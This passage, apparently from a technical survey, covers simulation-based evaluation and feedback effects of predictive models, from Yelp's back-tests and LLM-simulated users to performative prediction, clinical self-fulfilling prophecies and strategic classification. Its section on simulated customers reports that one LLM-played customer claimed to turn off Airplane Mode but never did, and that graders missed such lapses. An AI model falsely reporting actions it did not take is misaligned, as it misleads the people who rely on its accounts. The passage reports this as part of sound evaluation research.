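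The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing a planner on real logs and in at least one closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic. It notes that closed-loop scores also depend on details of the controller and on chance events in the simulator.

### Back-tests with predicted outcomes

Some simulators keep real inputs from the log and model only the outcomes. Yelp (2026) describes a hybrid back-test of this kind for its advertising business. Every day, Yelp's software decides how much of each advertiser's monthly budget to spend and how to split that amount between Yelp's own pages and partner sites. An ordinary back-test can't evaluate a new split, because the log contains only the clicks that the old split produced. Each day's budget also depends on earlier results, so a change on the first of the month affects the rest of it.

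For each day of a past month, the engine works in three steps:

1. Yelp's real budgeting code, with the proposed change, sets each campaign's budget and splits it.
2. Models that learned from past campaigns predict how many views, clicks and customer enquiries that budget would bring. The engine then draws whole numbers at random around these averages, to imitate the randomness of real users.
3. Yelp's real billing code charges the campaign, and the day's results feed into the next day's budget.

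In Yelp's example, a search program tries 25 combinations of settings in simulation to find the lowest cost per enquiry. The company then runs A/B tests on only the most promising ideas. This saves a lot of time because a live test takes about a month. Live tests also include too few advertisers to detect some effects. The simulation runs the real code, so it also exposes bugs before they can cost an advertiser money.

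The weakest part is the second step. Yelp checks that its models predict held-out data about as well as the data they learned from, but the held-out data also came from days when the old budgeting rule was in use. Suppose that rule spent more on roofers after storms, when many people needed a roofer anyway. If the models had no data on the weather, they would learn that large budgets bring many enquiries and overestimate the value of extra spending in a dry week. A held-out test wouldn't reveal this hidden confounding, which also biases off-policy evaluation.

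Searching through many settings makes the problem worse because it tends to pick settings whose results the models overestimate, much as the best of 100 back-tested trading rules tends to be a lucky one. Yelp uses the same models for every candidate to make the comparison fair, but this helps only if the models' errors affect all candidates about equally.

Yelp warns that the engine depends on its models and may miss major shifts in the behaviour of users or partners. The company reports that its experiments have become more accurate, but it hasn't published a comparison of the engine's predictions with later A/B results, which would be much stronger evidence.

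A language model can also stand in for the users. Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, gave language models a user's history and two ordered lists, such as playlists, and asked which list the user would prefer. They checked the answers for consistency. For example, a model should call two identical lists a tie, and its answer shouldn't depend on which list comes first. They also compared the answers with preferences calculated from logged behaviour. They propose the method only for choosing which systems to test live, which makes sense because a model could pass all these checks and still disagree with real users.

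### Language models that play users

Simulated users matter most when a system has to hold a conversation. A common test for customer-service agents, τ-bench, gives one language model the role of a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent being tested talks to this customer, looks things up and edits a database. A program then checks whether the database has the correct entries.

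The simulated customer gets private instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) studies a version in which these instructions include a persona, a goal, and lists of what the customer does and doesn't know. Under standing rules, the customer must give information only when the agent asks for it, invent nothing, and continue until the goal is met.

Simulated customers often break these rules. Jain and Sandhu kept the agent the same (GPT-5.5) and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one rule, most often by giving information too early. One customer opened with its name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Giving information early barely changed the agent's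 success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so the test had become easier in a way the score didn't reflect.

Another simulated customer said it was turning off Airplane Mode on its phone but never did. The language model that graded rule-following missed some failures of this kind. Of 54 telecom conversations in which the customer skipped a required action, 23 passed every criterion, so the true rate of rule-breaking may be higher than measured.

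#### Comparison with real people

A simulated customer can follow every rule and still behave unlike a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

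To compare behaviour, the researchers measured how often people and models did various things, then scored the similarity of each pair of rates as

2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates) × 100.

A behaviour scores 100 if people and simulated customers show it at equal rates. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which scores about 48. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also gave more details at once and rarely showed anger when something went wrong. On an overall index combining behaviour, task success and customers' ratings of the agent, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

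Better instructions may not fix this easily. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to correct the differences they had found. Some habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test on 50 tasks.

Average success rates can hide large errors on individual tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks that ranged evenly from 0% to 100% success with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks like a close match. To see whether it was, they grouped the tasks by difficulty and calculated

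calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated users|,

where w is the share of the human conversations at each level of difficulty. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with 60% simulated success, it managed only 39.0% with people.

Part of this gap may be due to chance. Each task had only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five. But chance can't explain why the simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). A company that tested only with simulated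 customers could easily miss that difference.

#### Ranking assistants with simulated users

A simulator that gets success rates wrong might still rank assistants correctly. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a mathematics problem or a document. They then had GPT-4o play the users and another model rate the assistants. With basic instructions, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. Detailed user profiles, covering traits such as message length and knowledge of the topic, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, and this method cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

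These figures may be somewhat optimistic for new assistants, because the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce. A profile may describe a student as struggling with a concept because the original tutor explained it badly, in which case the simulation would include information about that tutor's quality. A fairer test would use each profile to predict a different conversation from the one it came from.

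### Patients and medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks, simulated patients and real people in a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

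| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | about the same as people using a model |

People who used a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming a condition, and no better at choosing what to do. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers examined, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer.

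Neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted how well real people would do with the models. When the researchers gave the models exam questions on the same medical topics, in some cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where people using it scored below 20%. Participants simulated by a language model named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results correlated at best weakly with those of real people. The simulated participants presumably described their symptoms more completely and were better at picking out the useful part of a reply.

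The three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The study is still strong evidence that a model's score on a complete case description doesn't show how much it will help a person who has to decide what to mention.

People can also fail to benefit from advice when they don't have to write anything to get it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a case description, asked how urgent it was, and then showed them advice the researchers had already obtained. Accuracy hardly changed after advice from ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app. Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so people came much closer to its accuracy but didn't match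 it. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so the comparison between the two systems is more reliable than either change by itself.

Researchers are trying to make simulated patients less cooperative. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tested an antidepressant decision aid with simulated patients whose medical history, way of speaking and behaviour could vary separately. GPT-4.1 both played the patients and ran the decision aid, which raises the same concern as testing a planner in traffic that uses the planner's own formula. *VeriSim* (2026) added realistic communication problems to its simulated patients, and three medical models then scored 15.6 to 22.4 percentage points lower. Human evaluators rated the patients' realism 4.05 out of 5. This rating shows that the conversations looked convincing, but not that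 scores would drop by the same amount with real patients.

Simulated users can also be realistic in some ways but not others. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with human actors who play patients in medical training. The models reproduced the clinical content well but used too few hesitations and fillers and expressed emotion differently. Whether these differences matter depends on the test. Missing hesitations may not affect a chatbot's diagnosis, but they would matter in a test of whether it notices that a patient is confused.

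### Validating a simulator

A simulator can reproduce the log perfectly and still be wrong about what a new system would do. A better check is whether it reproduces the effect of a past change. Yelp could take an old A/B test, fit its prediction models only on data from before the test, simulate both versions, and compare the predicted difference with the real one. It should repeat this for several tests, including some in which the new version failed, because a simulator that always predicts a modest improvement would look accurate if checked only against successes.

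In driving, developers can make the simulated car brake or change lanes where the recorded car did not, and check whether the surrounding traffic responds sensibly. For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. The researchers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation. They also need to use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to test it, for the same reason that developers keep held-out data.

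Checking a simulation against one known effect often leaves a lot of room for error. Stanford's estimate of how much its deterioration alerts helped was so imprecise that it would be consistent with both a simulated ward where alerts barely help and one where they help a great deal.

The hospital can deal with this by running the simulation under a range of assumptions. Suppose it is considering a lower alert threshold that would produce 300 more alerts a month, 30 of them for patients who would otherwise deteriorate. If each alert leads to a 20-minute meeting, the change adds 100 hours of meetings a month. It would prevent 15 deteriorations a month if the meetings work half the time, but only 1.5 if they work 5% of the time. Under either assumption, the lower threshold reaches more patients in time, so the simulation supports that conclusion. Whether the meetings are worth the time depends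 on how often they work, which the hospital would have to measure on real wards.

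## When predictions change the outcomes they predict

If a hospital's alerts work, some of the deteriorations they predict never happen. The hospital's new records then differ from those it used to test the model, and the next model will learn from the new records. Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. A self-fulfilling prediction makes itself more likely to come true, and a self-defeating one makes itself less likely to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and make its traffic heavier.

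Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. For example, a pollster might publish a candidate's expected share of the vote, leading some voters to support the apparent winner. If a small change in the published share never causes a jump in the actual share, a graph of the actual share against the published one must somewhere meet the diagonal line where the two are equal, because both lie between 0 and 100%. A pollster who publishes the share at that point will be right. Finding that share is harder, because past elections without a published poll don't show how voters respond to one.

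### Performative risk

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. Write θ for the parameters that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people use that model. The performative risk of the model is

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with each case Z drawn from D(θ).

Deployment carries a risk that a model's predictions will change the outcomes they predict. The model then both makes the predictions and changes the cases used to score them.

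A model is performatively stable if, on the data that arise from its use, no other model would have a lower loss. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that arise from its own use. The stable model and the optimal model can be different. An invented example, with the same mathematics as the biased coin example in the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, shows why.

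Suppose half of a site's videos suit a visitor and half don't. When the site displays them all equally, visitors watch 70% of the videos that suit them and 30% of the others. The site then starts displaying videos according to the model's predictions. Each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the share that visitors watch, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2. The table shows the predictions for videos that suit the visitor. For the other videos, the prediction is 100% minus the one shown.

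| Model | Prediction | Share watched in use | Squared loss on old records | Squared loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on old records | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts 75% and visitors watch 75%, so the site has no reason to change it after seeing the new data. The optimal model exaggerates by almost 7 points and has the highest loss on the old records, but it has the lowest loss in use. Its exaggerated predictions push visitors towards watching nearly all of one kind and little of the other, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

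Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing loss "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to people as they are now, while steering changes people so that the model fits them better. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to replace it, even if a better model exists. Fybish and Susnjak add that a company with highly influential predictions can steer people towards whatever is most profitable for it.

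A model with low performative risk may still do no good. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework that defines this risk compares models in use only with one another, not with using no model. The framework therefore can't define the effect of deploying a model, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

### When retraining settles down

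Many companies deal with changing data by retraining their models regularly. In the video example, the first model predicts 70%, and the actual figure is 74%. A model retrained on the new data predicts 74%, and the actual figure then rises to 74.8%. Each correction is a fifth of the one before, so the predictions soon settle at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

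ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If retraining changes the parameters by a distance d, the distribution of the data shifts by at most εd. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point, and the smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or parameters change. After the data shift, the best-fitting parameters move by at most εdβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining therefore changes the parameters less than the one before.

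Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a navigation service predicts a jam and all take it whenever the service predicts clear traffic. If the service retrains each night on that day's traffic, it will keep alternating between predicting a jam and predicting clear traffic. No stable prediction exists because drivers switch abruptly between avoiding the road and taking it. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped, even when the feedback is very weak.

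If the feedback is weak and the assumptions hold, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. However, the loss of a typical neural network doesn't have the single-valley shape that the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The theorem also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when people use it, which excludes effects that build up over time.

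More recent work examines how much a developer can learn from a limited sample of people who are already reacting to the model. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developers use data on existing users to draw conclusions about future ones. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the sample makes the model look accurate for the whole population when it isn't. They prove bounds on the resulting error and find that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less a developer can learn from it. Retraining on the distorted sample can improve these bounds.

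### Why old records can't reveal the feedback gap

It would be convenient to estimate the strength of the feedback before anyone uses the model. Schmitt proves that passive records can't supply the estimate, even in a very simple case. Let

Y = μ(H) + βA + noise.

For example, tomorrow's change in a share's price could be modelled as Y = μ(H) + βA + noise, where μ(H) is the part that history predicts, A is the amount of trading that people do because of the forecast, and β is the effect of each unit of that trading on the price. In the old records nobody traded on the forecast, so A was always 0 and the equation reduces to Y = μ(H) + noise. Every value of β therefore fits the records equally well.

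The deployment risk still depends on β. Suppose a forecaster knows μ(H) exactly, and its users trade in proportion to the forecast, so that A = μ(H). Let μ(H) have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise have variance 0.25. The average squared error is then 0.25 in the old records and β² + 0.25 in use. The error in use is 0.25 if β is 0, 0.5 if β is 0.5, and 1.25 if β is −1. Even a century of old prices could not distinguish between these values of β.

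This shows that measuring feedback requires other evidence, not that feedback is large in any real market. Some records contain actions by earlier traders or doctors, but hidden confounding can bias estimates based on them. Choosing some actions at random, as trials do, avoids this problem.

### How crowding can reverse a ranking

Schmitt also shows that a forecaster with the lowest error on old records can have the highest once enough people use it. Suppose each day brings a signal H with a variance of 1, and the price change is H plus noise with a variance of 0.25. An accurate forecaster predicts H, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of H. When people trade on a forecast, their trades push the price change the other way by 1.35 times the forecast, multiplied by the adoption level α. If c is the share of H that a forecaster predicts, its average squared error is

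(c × (1 + 1.35α) − 1)² + 0.25.

| Adoption level α | Accurate forecaster (c = 1) | Cautious forecaster (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old records) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.444 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

At full adoption, a signal of 1 leads the accurate forecaster's users to trade so heavily that the price falls by 0.35 on average instead of rising by 1. The cautious forecaster predicts a rise of 0.25, and the price rises by 0.66.

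The accurate forecaster does badly here because its users trade too much, not because it has misread the signal. If they traded a quarter as heavily, they would move the price as much as the cautious forecaster's users do at full adoption. The accurate forecaster's error would then be 0.36, lower than 0.42. A firm might therefore do better to keep the accurate model and limit its trades.

Retraining wouldn't solve the problem at full adoption. For a signal of 1, a forecast of 0.43 would be stable because it would come true. But a firm that started with the accurate model and kept retraining would move from a forecast of 1 to −0.35, then to 1.47, getting further from 0.43 each time. The feedback is too strong for retraining to converge unless adoption is below about 0.74.

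Schmitt presents this as an illustration, not as evidence about any real asset. To support the mechanism, the paper cites research showing that trading signals lose predictive power after publication. It also cites the losses of August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies failed at the same time. The 2007 losses are the better evidence, since a published signal may also fade because it was only the luckiest of many that researchers had tried.

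### When feedback is small enough to ignore

For a single step ahead, Schmitt's bound on the feedback gap is

|feedback gap| ≤ L × E[κ(H) × |A|].

L is the most the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit. κ(H) is the most one unit of action can move the distribution of outcomes, and |A| is the size of the action.

Suppose a fund measures its forecasts by absolute error, for which L is 1. Its trades average 0.1% of a share's daily volume, and trading 1% of the volume moves the price by at most 0.1 percentage points. The feedback gap is then at most 0.01 percentage points, which is negligible if the forecasts are typically wrong by one percentage point. If the fund grew until its trades averaged 10% of the volume, the bound would rise to one point, and the fund could no longer use a back-test to judge how accurate its forecasts would be.

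The fund can't calculate the bound from passive records alone, because κ, like β, can't be estimated from them. It needs evidence from real trades or experiments. The bound also leaves out feedback that accumulates over many steps, and it is of little use for a hospital alert, which is meant to have a large effect on the outcome.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A self-fulfilling prediction can hide the harm it does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has been growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds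 it from the patients it would have helped most.

Invented figures show what the centre would see. Let the two groups be the same size.

| | Slow tumours: survival | Fast tumours: survival | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours treated | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

For every 200 patients, 20 more die within six months. These deaths widen the gap between the two groups, which makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors and so raises the model's AUC. A centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

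A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% of them now survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model to the new data. The refitted model would correctly predict 30% survival under the new policy, and that prediction would seem to justify the policy.

In numerical experiments with a range of plausible treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling prophecies could occur without extreme effects, and that the AUC could rise by more than 0.1.

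### Useful models that seem to decay

Conversely, a model can score worse after deployment because it helps patients. Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of untreated patients, one with a 40% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk group, and preventive treatment cuts that group's risk to 15%. The overall rate of heart attacks halves, from 25% to 12.5%, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the groups now have similar risks. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, causing the heart attack rate to rise again.

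Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that models that trigger the most effective treatment may look the least accurate, because the treatment prevents the outcomes they predict. They recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians follow it often and accuracy falls, that could be a sign of success.

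Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means harm and when it means benefit. They use a deliberately simple setting in which patients fall into two groups, the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
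| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because the new policy changes the treatment of only one group. If the two groups' outcomes diverge, the table shows whether the group whose treatment changed got better or worse. In a real hospital other things change too, and the researchers suggest using the table only to judge a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation.

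They also prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. Suppose 40% of a group had heart attacks before deployment, and the model predicted 40%. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, 40% still have heart attacks, so using it has prevented none in that group.

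Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems slightly too strong, because a model could help doctors stop a treatment that has no benefit, sparing patients the side effects and cost without changing the measured outcome. The result also depends on each group having its own prediction. If several kinds of patient share one predicted risk, improvement in some could offset harm to others and leave the model calibrated on average. Still, a model deployed to prevent an outcome will probably become less well calibrated if it succeeds.

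### When predictions become training data

The effects carry over into every later model that learns from the altered records. Balcarcel and colleagues give an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital trains a model on patients from 2015 to 2020 and offers ECMO only to those with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on data from 2020 to 2025, the model predicts 0% for this group. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't learn this from its records because none of them received it.

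Some of those patients would have died on ECMO too. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In both cases, the hospital's records contain a low prediction followed by a death, so staff can't tell from them which patients died because of the policy.

#### Two simulations of intensive care

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated how models affect later models, using 130,000 critical-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains their three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model does not flag.

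| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new one to predict death | The model for death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

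Retraining, which is meant to repair a model, made it worse in the first scenario. If a patient with dangerous test results gets treatment because of an alert and survives, the record links those results to survival. A model trained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous the results are without an alert. The second scenario shows that using a model for one outcome can distort the data for another, since patients who avoid kidney injury are also less likely to die. In the third, doctors act on one prediction, which makes the other out of date before anyone has used it. The sizes of these effects depend on how the simulation modelled doctors and treatments, so the simulation is better evidence for their direction than for their size.

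An earlier simulation, by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, assumed that alerts did harm. In it, doctors give palliative care to patients whom a model expects to die, so a patient with a false alarm dies of the lack of treatment. The researchers used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays between 1996 and 2019:

1. Train a model to predict death on an early part of the data, and set the alert threshold so that it flags 20% of survivors.
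2. Apply the model to the next batch of patients. For each survivor it flags, change the recorded outcome to death.
3. Retrain the model with the altered records, reset the threshold to flag 20% of recorded survivors, and repeat.

When tested on untouched records, a simple model flagged a larger share of survivors after each update. Its AUC barely changed, because the model still ranked patients in about the same order. Resetting the threshold slowed the increase in flagged survivors but didn't stop it, because many false alarms appeared as correct predictions in the altered records.

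The researchers also compared a model retrained every year with one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. The retrained model did much better without feedback, but the older model did better with it. Retraining on only the latest year was among the worst methods, although earlier research that didn't account for feedback had recommended it.

Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst case, and it is extreme, because few patients would die just because of a mistaken prediction. False alarms rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Vaid's simulation and this one both ended with more false alarms, although the alerts prevented deaths in one and caused them in the other. An increase in false alarms after retraining is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback caused the increase.

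Hospitals still choose retraining schedules by methods that can't detect whether a model's predictions change outcomes. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none, by running a model forward through a children's hospital's past data. This kind of test can show how often to retrain when patients or practices change for reasons unrelated to the model. But it can't show what would happen once staff act on the predictions, because they made all the recorded decisions without the model.

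### Predictive policing

The best-known example of a retraining loop comes from software that tells police where to patrol. In a 2016 simulation of one such product, PredPol, in Oakland, the software repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rates were. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) followed up on that simulation.

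Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with an urn. Suppose a city has two areas and one officer. The urn holds red balls for the first area and black balls for the second, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of that colour. The officer can't find crimes in the other area that day, so no ball is added for it.

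If the areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, either area's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and more data does not move it toward an even split. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first area and an 11% chance in the second, the second area's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. Under the paper's standard of patrols in proportion to crime, it should be about 52%.

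Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives the second area about 54% of patrols, which is close to 52%. The runaway loop therefore depends heavily on the kind of crime data the software uses. But the calculation assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. When they simulated PredPol, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

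Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes discovered in each area, in proportion to how often officers visit it. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the city drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. This corrects for unequal attention, much as inverse propensity weighting does, and it brought the simulated patrols back to about the right shares. It can't help with an area that officers never visit.

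### Learning from influenced records

Hospitals have fewer good options, because a doctor's response to a prediction is harder to record than a patrol. Adam and colleagues got their best results by excluding all model-flagged patients from later training data. In a real hospital, this would discard most of the new information about the sickest patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors had no access to a prediction or treated them despite a predicted poor outcome. Those patients could show whether the ECMO model's 9% was too low, as long as doctors didn't pick them for being unusually strong.

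All of these methods require the hospital to know which patients a prediction affected. Vaid and colleagues recommended in 2023 that health systems start tracking this. Two years later, Balcarcel and colleagues still found little guidance on how to update models safely. They also noted that TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for medical prediction models, didn't require developers to report how treatment in response to predictions might affect a model's performance.

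A more thorough solution is prediction under intervention. An ordinary model estimates a patient's risk under whatever care similar patients received, whereas this kind of model estimates the risk under a stated treatment, such as the chance of dying with ECMO and without it. Doctors can compare the two estimates, and a change in how often they use ECMO doesn't by itself make either one wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where the data allow it, but the estimates are reliable only if they come from randomised trials or from records that include every important reason for the doctors' choices. For the stem-cell patients, the hospital would also need records of some who received ECMO, which it no longer produces because of its own policy.

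## When the people being scored adapt to the model

People who know or guess which information a model uses can change it before the model scores them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. A university could use the number of books to select students, but parents who found out could buy many books that nobody reads.

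Lenders face the same problem when borrowers change their payment patterns to suit the model, which breaks the correlations it learned. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider this harder to fix than the effect of interest rates on defaults. A bank can account for that effect by predicting a borrower's risk separately for each interest rate.

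Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game with two moves. The decision maker publishes a rule f. A person with features x then moves to the features x′ that maximise

benefit of the decision f(x′) − cost of moving from x to x′.

Someone who already passes changes nothing. Anyone else looks for the easiest way to change their features so that they pass, and does so if the benefit exceeds the effort. The decision maker wants the rule to be right about the original features, but sees only the new ones.

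### A loan with a threshold

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600. Applicants will spend up to 5 units of effort to get approved, and each unit raises their score by 10 points without changing their ability to repay. Everyone who starts at 550 or more can therefore pass. If the lender raises the minimum score to 650, only people who started at 600 or more will pass.

| Original score | Bar at 600, before applicants adapt | Bar at 600, after they adapt | Bar at 650, after they adapt |
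|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 560 | Rejected | Approved, pays 4 | Rejected |
| 610 | Approved | Approved | Approved, pays 4 |
| 660 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The higher bar restores the original selection, but sound applicants with scores between 600 and 649 now have to spend to reach it. If their scores are evenly spread, they spend an average of about 2.5 units each, half of what the loan is worth to them.

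A held-out test on records from before applicants knew the rule would not detect any of this. It would even favour the wrong bar, 600, because on those records 600 selects the right people and 650 rejects every sound applicant who scored below it.

Raising the bar works here because every applicant gains the same number of points per unit. Suppose instead that half the applicants know someone in the business and get 20 points for 1 unit. Then no single bar selects the right people from both groups. Applicants with a contact can gain 100 points, so a bar of 650 admits any who start at 550 or above. A bar of 700 would keep out the weak ones among them, but also the sound applicants without a contact who start between 600 and 649.

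The difficulty of finding a good rule depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that a developer can efficiently find a rule close to the best possible if each set of features has its own price, as books do. For costs in general, they prove that even finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always works.

### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes a feature the model uses without changing the outcome it predicts, as when a borrower raises their score in a way that doesn't affect repayment. Improvement changes the outcome too. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of an exam, which can lead students to study and so to know more.

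The same change in a feature may or may not reflect a change in the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a credit score depends on how much of their card limit people use. A woman who owes £4,000 on a card with a £5,000 limit uses 80% of it. She can halve that figure by paying off £2,000, which probably makes her less likely to default, or by getting the limit raised to £10,000, which leaves her debt unchanged.

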